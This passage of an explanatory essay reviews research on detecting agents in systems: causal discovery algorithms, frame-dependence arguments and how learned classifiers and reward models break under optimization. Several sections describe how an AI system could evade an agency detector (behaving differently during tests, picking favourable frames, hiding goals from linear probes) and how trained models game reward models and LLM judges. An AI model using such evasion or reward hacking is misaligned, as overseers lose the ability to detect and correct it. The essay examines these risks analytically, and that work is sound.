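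1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops W from affecting other variables. This indicates that W matters for its own sake.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ once the experimenter stops V from affecting other variables. This indicates that V was adapting because of its consequences.

The experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting its payoff by awarding cheese on a coin flip. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position by carrying it to the right-hand square in every run. In both cases the mouse must have time to learn about the change. The table gives the mouse's chance of getting cheese.

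| Condition | Chooses right | Chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Coin flip awards the cheese, whatever the ice | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| Carried right, cheese there with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |
| Carried right, cheese there with probability 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |

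An adaptive mouse switches sides when the cheese moves or the ice gets much worse, so D̃ responds to both Ũ and X̃. If a coin flip decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from X̃ is not terminal. The arrow from Ũ is terminal because U affects nothing else in the graph, and a mouse that the experimenter always carries to the right has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves.

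### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 turns the results of such experiments into a graph:

1. For every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and change the first. Draw an arrow if the distribution of the second changes.
2. Check that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism.
3. Test every arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions above, and mark those that meet both as terminal.

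Algorithm 2 then identifies agents by labeling a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. In the mouse example, it labels D as a decision and U as its utility. If X causes Y and Y causes Z by fixed laws, there are no terminal edges, and the algorithm correctly finds no agent.

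Testing every combination is slow. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs, and ruling out an arrow for one pair can mean trying all 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables, or nearly 100 million settings across all pairs. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that need additional assumptions.

DeepMind, where much of the team worked, described the two algorithms as a precise experimental process that can help assess whether a system contains an agent (DeepMind, 2022). A team member was more cautious in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, writing that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. In this person's view, the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise.

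### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms identify every decision, utility and agent correctly under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to each other and separate from those of other agents. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If an agent's decision affects its utility only through another agent's reaction, the algorithm misses the decision.
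2. Every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism, which requires that it know about the change. An agent that doesn't know, or doesn't respond, looks like a rock.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always breaks the tie in the same way. Otherwise it may switch policies for no reason, and the algorithm can mislabel it.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms. If anything else adapts to its own consequences, the algorithm labels it as a decision too.
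5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. If the experimenter can only vary the probability of cheese on the right between 0.6 and 0.9, going right is always better, so even a perfectly adaptive mouse never switches.

Assuming that only decisions adapt in this way is close to assuming the definition itself. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms find what meets the definition of an agent, but it gives no independent reason to accept that definition.

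The assumption about ties excludes some ordinary animal behavior. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to the right in every run, but the mouse keeps straining toward wherever the cheese usually is. Its choice still follows the cheese even though the choice has no effect, so Algorithm 1 removes the terminal label and Algorithm 2 doesn't recognize the mouse as an agent. An AI system could evade detection in the same way, with very little effort, by continuing to adapt when adapting makes no difference.

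The proof assumes that agents respond optimally, which few real agents do, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem on world models permits a limited loss of payoff. In practice, Algorithm 1 needs only a detectable change in behavior. If a mouse goes right 80% of the time before the cheese moves and 60% afterward, about 80 runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an AI system shifted only from 52% to 48%, the same test would need about 2,450 runs in each condition. The system would give up nearly all the benefit of adapting, but only during the test.

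Algorithm 2 can find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may then report agents that aren't there. Kenton and colleagues list four:

- The model includes the agent's utility, or something through which the decision affects it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behavior.
- The experimenter can make a change that alters the best policy.
- The agent can learn of the change.

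This weaker guarantee suits a rule that protects agents, because it concerns agents that a detector might miss. But an optimizer can evade detection by making any one of the conditions fail. At the quarry, for example, it could let the inspector move the cheese but seal in the smell, so the mouse never finds out that the cheese has moved.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

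Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is part of an agent. A policy frozen after training generally isn't an agent by itself. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

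In the online discussion, a member of the team applied the same reasoning to spinal reflexes and to an ant's decision to fight, both of which would differ if the animal had evolved in another world. The team member suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without further design, training or evolution. The term would cover humans but probably not ants.

The test gives a less clear result for a language model whose weights are frozen but which adapts to what it reads. Suppose the model steers a toy mouse and receives a record of all previous runs. After ten runs with the cheese on the left, it starts going left. Whether it passes depends on what counts as its policy. It passes if the policy is how it responds to the present scene, since that has changed, but fails if the policy is the fixed rule that turns the whole record into the next move. A real mouse could fail for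 the same reason if the experimenter treated its entire past as an input.

### Detectors that warn and detectors that protect

The frozen-policy result leaves a large gap in a detector meant to warn people about dangerous AI systems. A frozen policy can run a quarry competently in every situation its training covered, yet its developers could get a verdict of "no agent" by ending training before the inspection. Including the training process in the inspection closes the gap, but the inspector must then retrain the system in changed environments or predict what retraining would produce.

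Mechanism variables can also reveal a danger that an ordinary graph does not show. Earlier researchers proposed a recommendation system that would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how developers build the user model. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and training produces a different policy. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the influence is goal-directed.

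A detector meant to protect moral patients could miss a mouse that cannot learn because of brain damage but may still feel pain. If the system being tested included evolution, the mouse would pass, but so would grass, and the quarry could then dig almost nowhere. It is also unclear what such a rule would protect, because evolution does most of the adapting and would continue after the quarry had killed the mouse.

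### Watching compared with experimenting

Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available and leave discovery from observation alone to future work. Experiments are harder to fool than observation because the inspector can choose the changes after the optimizer has acted. Suppose an inspector divides the runs into 20 batches and flips a coin before each one to decide which side usually has the cheese. A mechanical mouse that follows a prerecorded sequence of moves has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the better side in all 20 batches.

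This protection fails against a toy that adapts, and even a simple toy can do so. Suppose a clockwork mouse has one bit of memory, which it uses to repeat a move that brought cheese and to switch after a move that didn't. Over the long term, it goes right in 70% of runs in the original setting and in 30% after the cheese moves. If the experimenter carries it to the same square every time, both moves bring cheese equally often, so it goes right half the time wherever the cheese is. Its arrow from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal, and the algorithms produce the same graph for the toy as for a real mouse.

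If we accept that the toy is a very simple agent, the quarry could use these toys instead of its field mice to meet a quota of agents.

Random changes also don't help against a system that recognizes tests and stops adapting during them. An inspector can make the tests harder to recognize by hiding the changes among natural ones, such as shifts in the weather. The system must still be able to detect the changes, or it won't adapt to them and the test will miss it.

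Experiments can also harm the beings they are meant to protect. Testing whether a mouse adapts to a shortage of food may require making it hungry. Checking for terminal edges requires a period in which nothing the mouse does affects what happens to it. The test works best with things the subject cares about, so an experimenter who varies only trivial comforts may miss an agent that doesn't care about them. Simulating the mouse would spare the real one, but an accurate enough simulation might itself be a moral patient.

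An inspector could begin with harmless changes, such as moving food without reducing it, and stop as soon as the subject adapts. Only subjects that don't adapt would undergo harsher experiments, but these might include animals too frightened to explore.

### Groups that act as one agent

Testing systems one at a time may miss an agent made of several parts. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, are concerned that simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. They treat a group as an agent if modeling it as rationally pursuing a goal successfully predicts its behavior.

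Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show how this can happen. In a simple example, a mouse has two parts. The critic estimates the chance of getting cheese for each move and is scored on the accuracy of its estimates. The actor chooses a move, and its score is the critic's estimate for that move. Neither score directly rewards getting cheese. But when the cheese moves from right to left, the critic's estimate for going right falls from 0.70 to 0.30, its estimate for going left rises from 0.30 to 0.70, and the actor switches to going left.

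Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find two agents in an actor-critic system, but they suggest that a coarser model would show a single agent pursuing the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a system that makes one decision. The choice of model affects the safety analysis. A seemingly reasonable model that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

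The proof relies on causal abstraction, a way to check whether a simple model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. The modeler specifies how detailed variables and interventions translate into simpler ones. The simple model is valid if it predicts the same summarized outcomes as the detailed model after every intervention that has a translation. Jørgensen and colleagues then check whether a decision in the simple model responds rationally to some utility function. Any behavior maximizes a constant utility function, so they call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same observations in at least two settings.

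Two agents with the same goal can act differently from a single agent. Suppose two mice push a log, and each receives a payoff of 2 if both push right, 1 if both push left and 0 if they push in opposite directions. If both are pushing left, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both mice would push right. The mice would too if each assumed that the other would follow its choice. Algorithm 2 still assigns both decisions to one agent because they share a utility.

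Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries in which 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences, trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's goal, and predicted the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels:

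- When payments made it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, the error was 95% lower than the baseline's.
- When each country adopted its median vote, the error was 89% lower.
- When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher.

The result for honest reporting mainly checks the method, because the mathematics guarantees that each country has a goal of the assumed form. The median vote has no such guarantee, so its result is better evidence that the approach is useful. The failure under random choice is partly due to luck, since no prediction made before the draw could be accurate for every citizen who might be drawn.

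Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. A decision in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if the parts behind it follow fixed rules and the summary keeps all the information about what those parts observe. If the summary discards information, a fixed rule can look adaptive. Suppose a toy turns left at a red lamp and right at a green one, and the lamp is red whenever the cheese is usually on the left. If the model records only that the lamp is lit, the toy seems to change its rule when the cheese's usual side changes. An optimizer that influences how inspectors summarize a system could therefore make a non-agent look like an agent.

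The same result could help check AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their claims. Debate may fail if the systems collude, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that ruling out collective agency could provide some assurance. The assurance would be weak for frozen models. If each debater's policy counts as a fixed rule, a summary that keeps all the debaters' observations can't show a non-trivial collective agent, even if training has already taught the debaters to deceive the judge together.

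## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Every test described so far can give a different result if an observer redraws the system's boundary, picks other variables or considers other goals. Together these choices make up a frame. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, so a formula or classifier could detect agency only within a particular frame, not as an objective property of the system.

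### Dennett's three stances

Dennett also described a design stance, between the physical and intentional stances, in which an observer predicts a system from what its parts are for. Someone can predict a mousetrap from the tension in its spring, from the fact that traps snap shut when something moves the bait, or from the assumption that the trap wants to catch mice. Assuming that the trap wants something adds nothing to the prediction, but attributing wants to a mouse is the only practical way to predict much of what it does. On Dennett's view, if two different sets of beliefs and desires predicted a mouse equally well, no deeper fact about the mouse would make one set the correct one.

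### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings is, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not. Kenton and colleagues, whose causal experiments test for something like this, acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the model includes.
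- An agent has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°", and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior at all.
- An agent adapts to what it senses. A fixed rule that turns inputs into actions adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

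The four conditions don't support the conclusion equally well. Moving the boundary changes which system the observer is asking about, so "the person" and "the person with the stick" can get different verdicts without any conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions remain. But one of those depends on which variables the observer includes, and leaving out a variable may only make the description incomplete. The argument therefore rests mainly on goals and adaptation. Even there, a verdict can depend on the observer's choice while other facts about the system do not, just as observers moving at different speeds disagree about how fast two cars are going but agree on whether the cars collide.

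### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by looking for cases that break behavioral measures such as MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. They offer three:

- A mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering at random.
- A stone "craves" cheese but can't move. Whatever it does is the best it can do.
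- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every route is then optimal for a collector of black holes.

MEG gives the first two cases a score of zero, because a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in those cases, so all behavior in them is equally goal-directed. An inspector can often avoid this problem by putting cheese in the grid, but the practical danger is that an optimizer removes the cheese before the inspection.

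The black hole is harder to deal with, because the score depends on how the model defines an outcome. If only the mouse's final location matters, its choices make no difference and it scores zero, even if it takes the shortest route. The same behavior scores highly if arriving sooner is better.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to specify a goal. Adding a condition to a mouse's supposed goal may produce another goal that fits its behavior just as well. If all the cheese so far was yellow, "get cheese" and "get yellow cheese" fit equally well. With 20 such untested conditions, each of which can be included or left out, more than a million goals fit the record. An experiment with white cheese would settle only one of the 20 conditions.

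This problem matters less for detecting agents, since all million goals imply that the mouse is after something. It's more serious for a proposal like PreDCA, which has to work out what people want in order to serve them. It also limits what an inspector can learn from a system's internals. A mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and a probe of its brain would then find only "yellow".

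Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the model used to measure it. They accept such scores as a tool if users state the assumptions behind them. For safety testing, they would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them, though they concede that the simulations would have to anticipate how people will later use them.

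### Putnam's rock

An older argument suggests that a rock can be described as almost anything if the frame is loose enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock, so it never repeats its exact physical state. The groups of states it passes through in the seven successive minutes are labelled s₁ to s₇. If a is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence abababa, as the automaton requires.

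The construction works for any automaton without inputs if the rock never repeats a state and the observer may group the rock's states in any way. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock would have to go from a to b even if a gust of wind had disturbed it, and it would need correct transitions for states that never came up. But he finds that this requirement excludes surprisingly little. A system with a clock and a dial meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs. The clock reliably runs through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it.

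Automata with inputs are harder to implement, because the system must respond correctly even to inputs it never received. But a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, one machine might always print zero, while another checks whether each input number is prime and then prints zero anyway. The first machine implements the second if it has a dial and an input recorder. Chalmers avoids this result by dividing the automaton's state into components and requiring a separate physical region for each, so that very few systems implement a complex automaton.

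In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements an automaton's trace, the series of states the automaton passes through on one run. An inspector who only watches a system sees only a trace, so Chalmers's reply helps only inspectors who experiment. Shagrir, another philosopher of computation, argues that even strict theories allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. An inspector could then find an agent under one correct description of the system and miss it under another.

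### Matching algorithms to neural networks

Researchers who want to know which algorithm a neural network runs face a modern version of this problem. They look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they take the activations that supposedly encode one variable, copy them from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran that algorithm.

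With a flexible map, an observer can find variables that the network doesn't seem to have. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of pictures either both match or both mismatch. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit in which one part checks the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair. But an observer can define "the second pair matches" as "the circuit's two parts agree", which is always correct. Under that definition, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, though an experimenter has to alter both parts to change the algorithm's variable for the first pair.

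Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result. They allow any reversible map within each layer of a network and use only activations that can arise from actual inputs and earlier interventions. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets these conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
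3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

In experiments, flexible maps worked even without the last condition. Sutter and colleagues used a language task in which two friends find something, one gives it away, and the model has to name the recipient. They got a perfect match with models whose weights were still random. On the picture-style task, which used vectors of numbers, an untrained network reached over 80%. The maps were apparently performing much of the computation themselves. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that a map hadn't seen in training. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

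These results are a problem for detectors that look for agency in a system's internal structure. If a network that plans a route to the cheese and a network that has memorized every move both meet the conditions, an unrestricted map can match both to the same planning algorithm. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to Richens and Everitt's result that robust agents learn causal models. Neither result restricts how the algorithm or causal model maps onto the system's states.

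### Choosing the frame to get the verdict

An optimizer that controls how a system is described can often change whether the system is judged to be an agent without changing the system itself. For example, it could give an inspector a model of the animals at a quarry that records only each animal's average position over a year. The model would omit a mouse's daily choices, even though the mouse still makes them. Supporters of structural definitions hoped that changing the judgment would require a difficult change to the agent, but it may require only an argument about which variables to measure.

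This can happen even if the frames are limited to a list of reasonable ones. Suppose an inspector may use any of 50 frames, each with an independent 5% chance of missing a particular mouse. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the quarry system picks the frame, it will probably find one that lets it dig.

The inspector can prevent this by committing to a frame before the system starts planning. The optimizer must then search for changes to the world that the chosen frame handles badly. A frame chosen in advance may also work better for field mice than for an unfamiliar machine.

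### Real patterns and simple mappings

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) resists the conclusion that agency is only in the observer's mind. He counts a pattern as real if it supports predictions from a description much shorter than a complete list of the details. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts his answer to the philosopher Robert Nozick that an alien that could compute all the physics but never used the intentional stance would miss something real.

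Putnam's rock fails this test. An observer needs a table with about 1 bit per turn to interpret the rock's states as a mouse's irregular sequence of left and right turns. After 1,000 turns, the table contains about 1,000 bits and still doesn't predict the next turn. One short rule is enough to read the turns from the mouse's own position, however many turns it makes.

Millhouse (2021) makes this a condition on the mapping, which a short program must be able to compute. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* requires the mapping to be simple compared with the computation it supposedly reveals. Otherwise a list of consecutive integers could count as running any program, with each integer standing for one step. These conditions exclude the rock, but they don't settle whether a thermostat has a goal, because both descriptions of a thermostat are short.

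Researchers studying neural networks often allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the activations within a layer was enough to find the pair-checking algorithm in a trained network. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiments, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout.

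Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a layered, non-linear arrangement. A detector limited to linear maps might miss a goal stored this way, so an optimizer could train a system to store its goals like that. Allowing more complex maps would make evasion harder but spoofing easier, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks. Geiger and colleagues would judge a map partly by how well it predicts behavior in new situations, a test that the maps trained on a fixed set of names failed. An inspector could apply this test by fitting a map to some experiments and checking its predictions against others kept secret.

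### A formal version of the intentional stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat goals as something an observer attributes and ask which attributions are consistent. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back inputs and sometimes registers a success. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment represents both the system's goal and its beliefs, so it needn't resemble the real one.

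Every system has a permissible attribution, since any behavior is optimal in an environment where success is certain. A stricter observer might require an environment in which the system's behavior is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that, without limits on memory, exactly the deterministic systems meet this requirement. The requirement would make a poor agent detector because it admits a clockwork mouse but excludes a real mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

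They also show how to update an attribution as the system acts and senses, using Bayes' rule and the added assumption that the system hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose a mouse calls to warn its mate but can't tell whether the mate heard. More calls help only if the mate didn't hear, so the mouse acts as if it didn't, even though an outside observer might think it probably did. If memory is unlimited, some updated attribution is always permissible, so requiring consistency over time doesn't exclude rocks either. The observer still needs a separate preference, such as one for simple goals.

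### Scores over a set of frames

An inspector who can't justify a single frame could calculate a score in every permitted frame and report the highest and lowest. MacDermott and colleagues already do part of this when they take the highest MEG over a set of goals. To enforce a rule that protects agents, the inspector would use the highest score, so the quarry system could hide a mouse only by making it score low in every frame. If the rule instead sets a quota of agents, the inspector would use the lowest score, and a clockwork mouse would count only if it passed in every frame.

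The range is informative only if the set is limited, because with unrestricted goals every deterministic system's scores run from zero to the maximum. Even reasonable frames can produce many false alarms if there are a lot of them. If each of 50 frames wrongly flags 5% of rocks, independently of the others, a detector that uses the highest score flags about 92% of rocks. In practice the frames' errors would overlap, which would reduce false alarms but also make it easier to find one disguise that works in every frame.

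## How learned classifiers fare under optimization pressure

The dispute over generated faces depended on the difference between drawing typical images and searching for high-scoring ones. Researchers have measured how learned classifiers perform under such a search mainly in image recognition, text scoring and the board game Go.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss rises as the probability of the correct label falls. Training calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels of an image and adjust them to raise the loss. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, may look unchanged to a person while the classifier confidently mislabels it.

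Many tiny changes to a classifier's input can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 color values in a small photo, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If each value can move by about 3% of its range, an attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 0.2, so tests with random noise would miss the problem.

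The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reviews two explanations of why trained networks make such errors. In one, Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers pick up real patterns that people don't notice. They trained a model only on images that had been altered to fool a classifier and given the wrong label to match. For example, a bird altered to register as a bicycle was labeled "bicycle". The model still did well on ordinary photos, so the patterns people don't notice must carry real information about what a photo shows.

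Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, one with radius 1 and the other 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on both spheres, but random testing had almost no chance of finding them.

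### Training against an attacker

In 2017 Madry and colleagues described robust training as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the loss. The attacker picks the change δ in the permitted set S that raises the loss most. The trainer picks the weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice, the training program approximates the attacker's choice by changing the image in several small steps that raise the loss, bringing it back within the permitted range after each step.

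The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, where the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record at the time with a model that classified 93.68% of unaltered photos correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. The 73.71% is an upper limit on the model's robustness, since a better attack might lower it. A model's certified accuracy counts only the photos for which a proof shows that no permitted change causes a misclassification, so it can't exceed the model's accuracy under attack.

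To compare the model with people, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked photos that the model had got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. This estimate is generous because the attack targeted the model rather than the people. The team judged 727 of the photos invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of these, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid photos, the model scored 79.49% and people about 96%.

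More computing power alone would close the gap very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on this test, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. They also predict that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power, which is consistent with the share of photos that had become invalid.

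Robust training brings a classifier's errors closer to human ones. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues attacked robustly trained classifiers with somewhat larger image changes, up to a total size of 30, where two ordinary photos typically differ by about 130. These changes also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers had apparently learned to use much of the same visual information that people use. But the result also means that an optimizer can use a classifier to find errors that people make.

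In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful intelligence would always find strange errors in networks trained this way, and that no feasible amount of computing would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough model and enough data. The essay tentatively treats Gaziv and colleagues' result as evidence for Christiano's view. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate suggests that the required model size and data may be out of reach without better methods, even for thumbnail photos and tiny changes to them.

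### Optimizing against a learned score

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when optimization pushes the predicted score too far. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labeled comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized answers for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

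They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The true score R followed two formulas:

- R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score.
- R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

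| Answers drawn (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | −1.25 |

On this curve, the best of a million answers has a true score of about 0.38, no better than the best of two. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

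For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. KL divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so a safe value of d for one is a poor guide to a safe value for the other. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score fell more slowly. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels partway through should also help. If a and b stay the same, the formula starts again from d = 0. In the example, one retraining halfway to d = 7.4 would raise the final score from zero to about 2.6. The calculation assumes that someone can label the new answers correctly.

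Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length, which models are known to exploit, didn't stop performance from declining and may have made the decline worse.

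### More data, more judges and stronger judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a larger set of labels helps. They prove that the gain in true score over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of labeled comparisons, K the KL divergence, σ the spread of true scores and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks lowering the true score. Because the limit grows with the square root of ln M, doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. A designer who had used 1,000 would need a trillion.

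They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model to provide the true scores, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score each proxy could reach grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula.

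For a planner that picks the best of n plans, K is roughly ln n − 1, so to keep K near ln(pM), n can grow only in proportion to the number of labels. A detector with 100,000 labels might support a choice among hundreds of thousands of plans, and far fewer if each label is relevant to few situations. The proof assumes that a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison, so a detector with a good general concept of agency could do better. But the language models in the experiment could generalize, and their gains still grew slowly.

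Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the learned reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the starting model's answers, and that averaging brings them closer. However, shared mistakes limit how much averaging can help. If each of k judges has error variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.3, ten judges reduce the variance to 0.37, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.3.

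Optimizers seem to find the mistakes that judges share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with several models evaluating its solutions. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. Accuracy had also collapsed with a single evaluator. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. It also reports that when judges share a mild doubt about one kind of correct answer, the model they train may refuse to give such answers. Similarly, a panel of judges slightly unsure about dormice could teach a quarry system to ignore them altogether.

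Recent judges are often large language models with far more general knowledge than the reward models of 2022, but optimizers still exploit them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes judges that rewarded answers consisting only of punctuation. It also reports that models trained against a judge without a reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and that these errors can fool judges from other model families. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language models judging mathematics without having seen examples were easy to exploit. As a safeguard, the survey proposes using evidence that neither the judge nor the system being judged controls, such as questions whose answers a simple rule can check.

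### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

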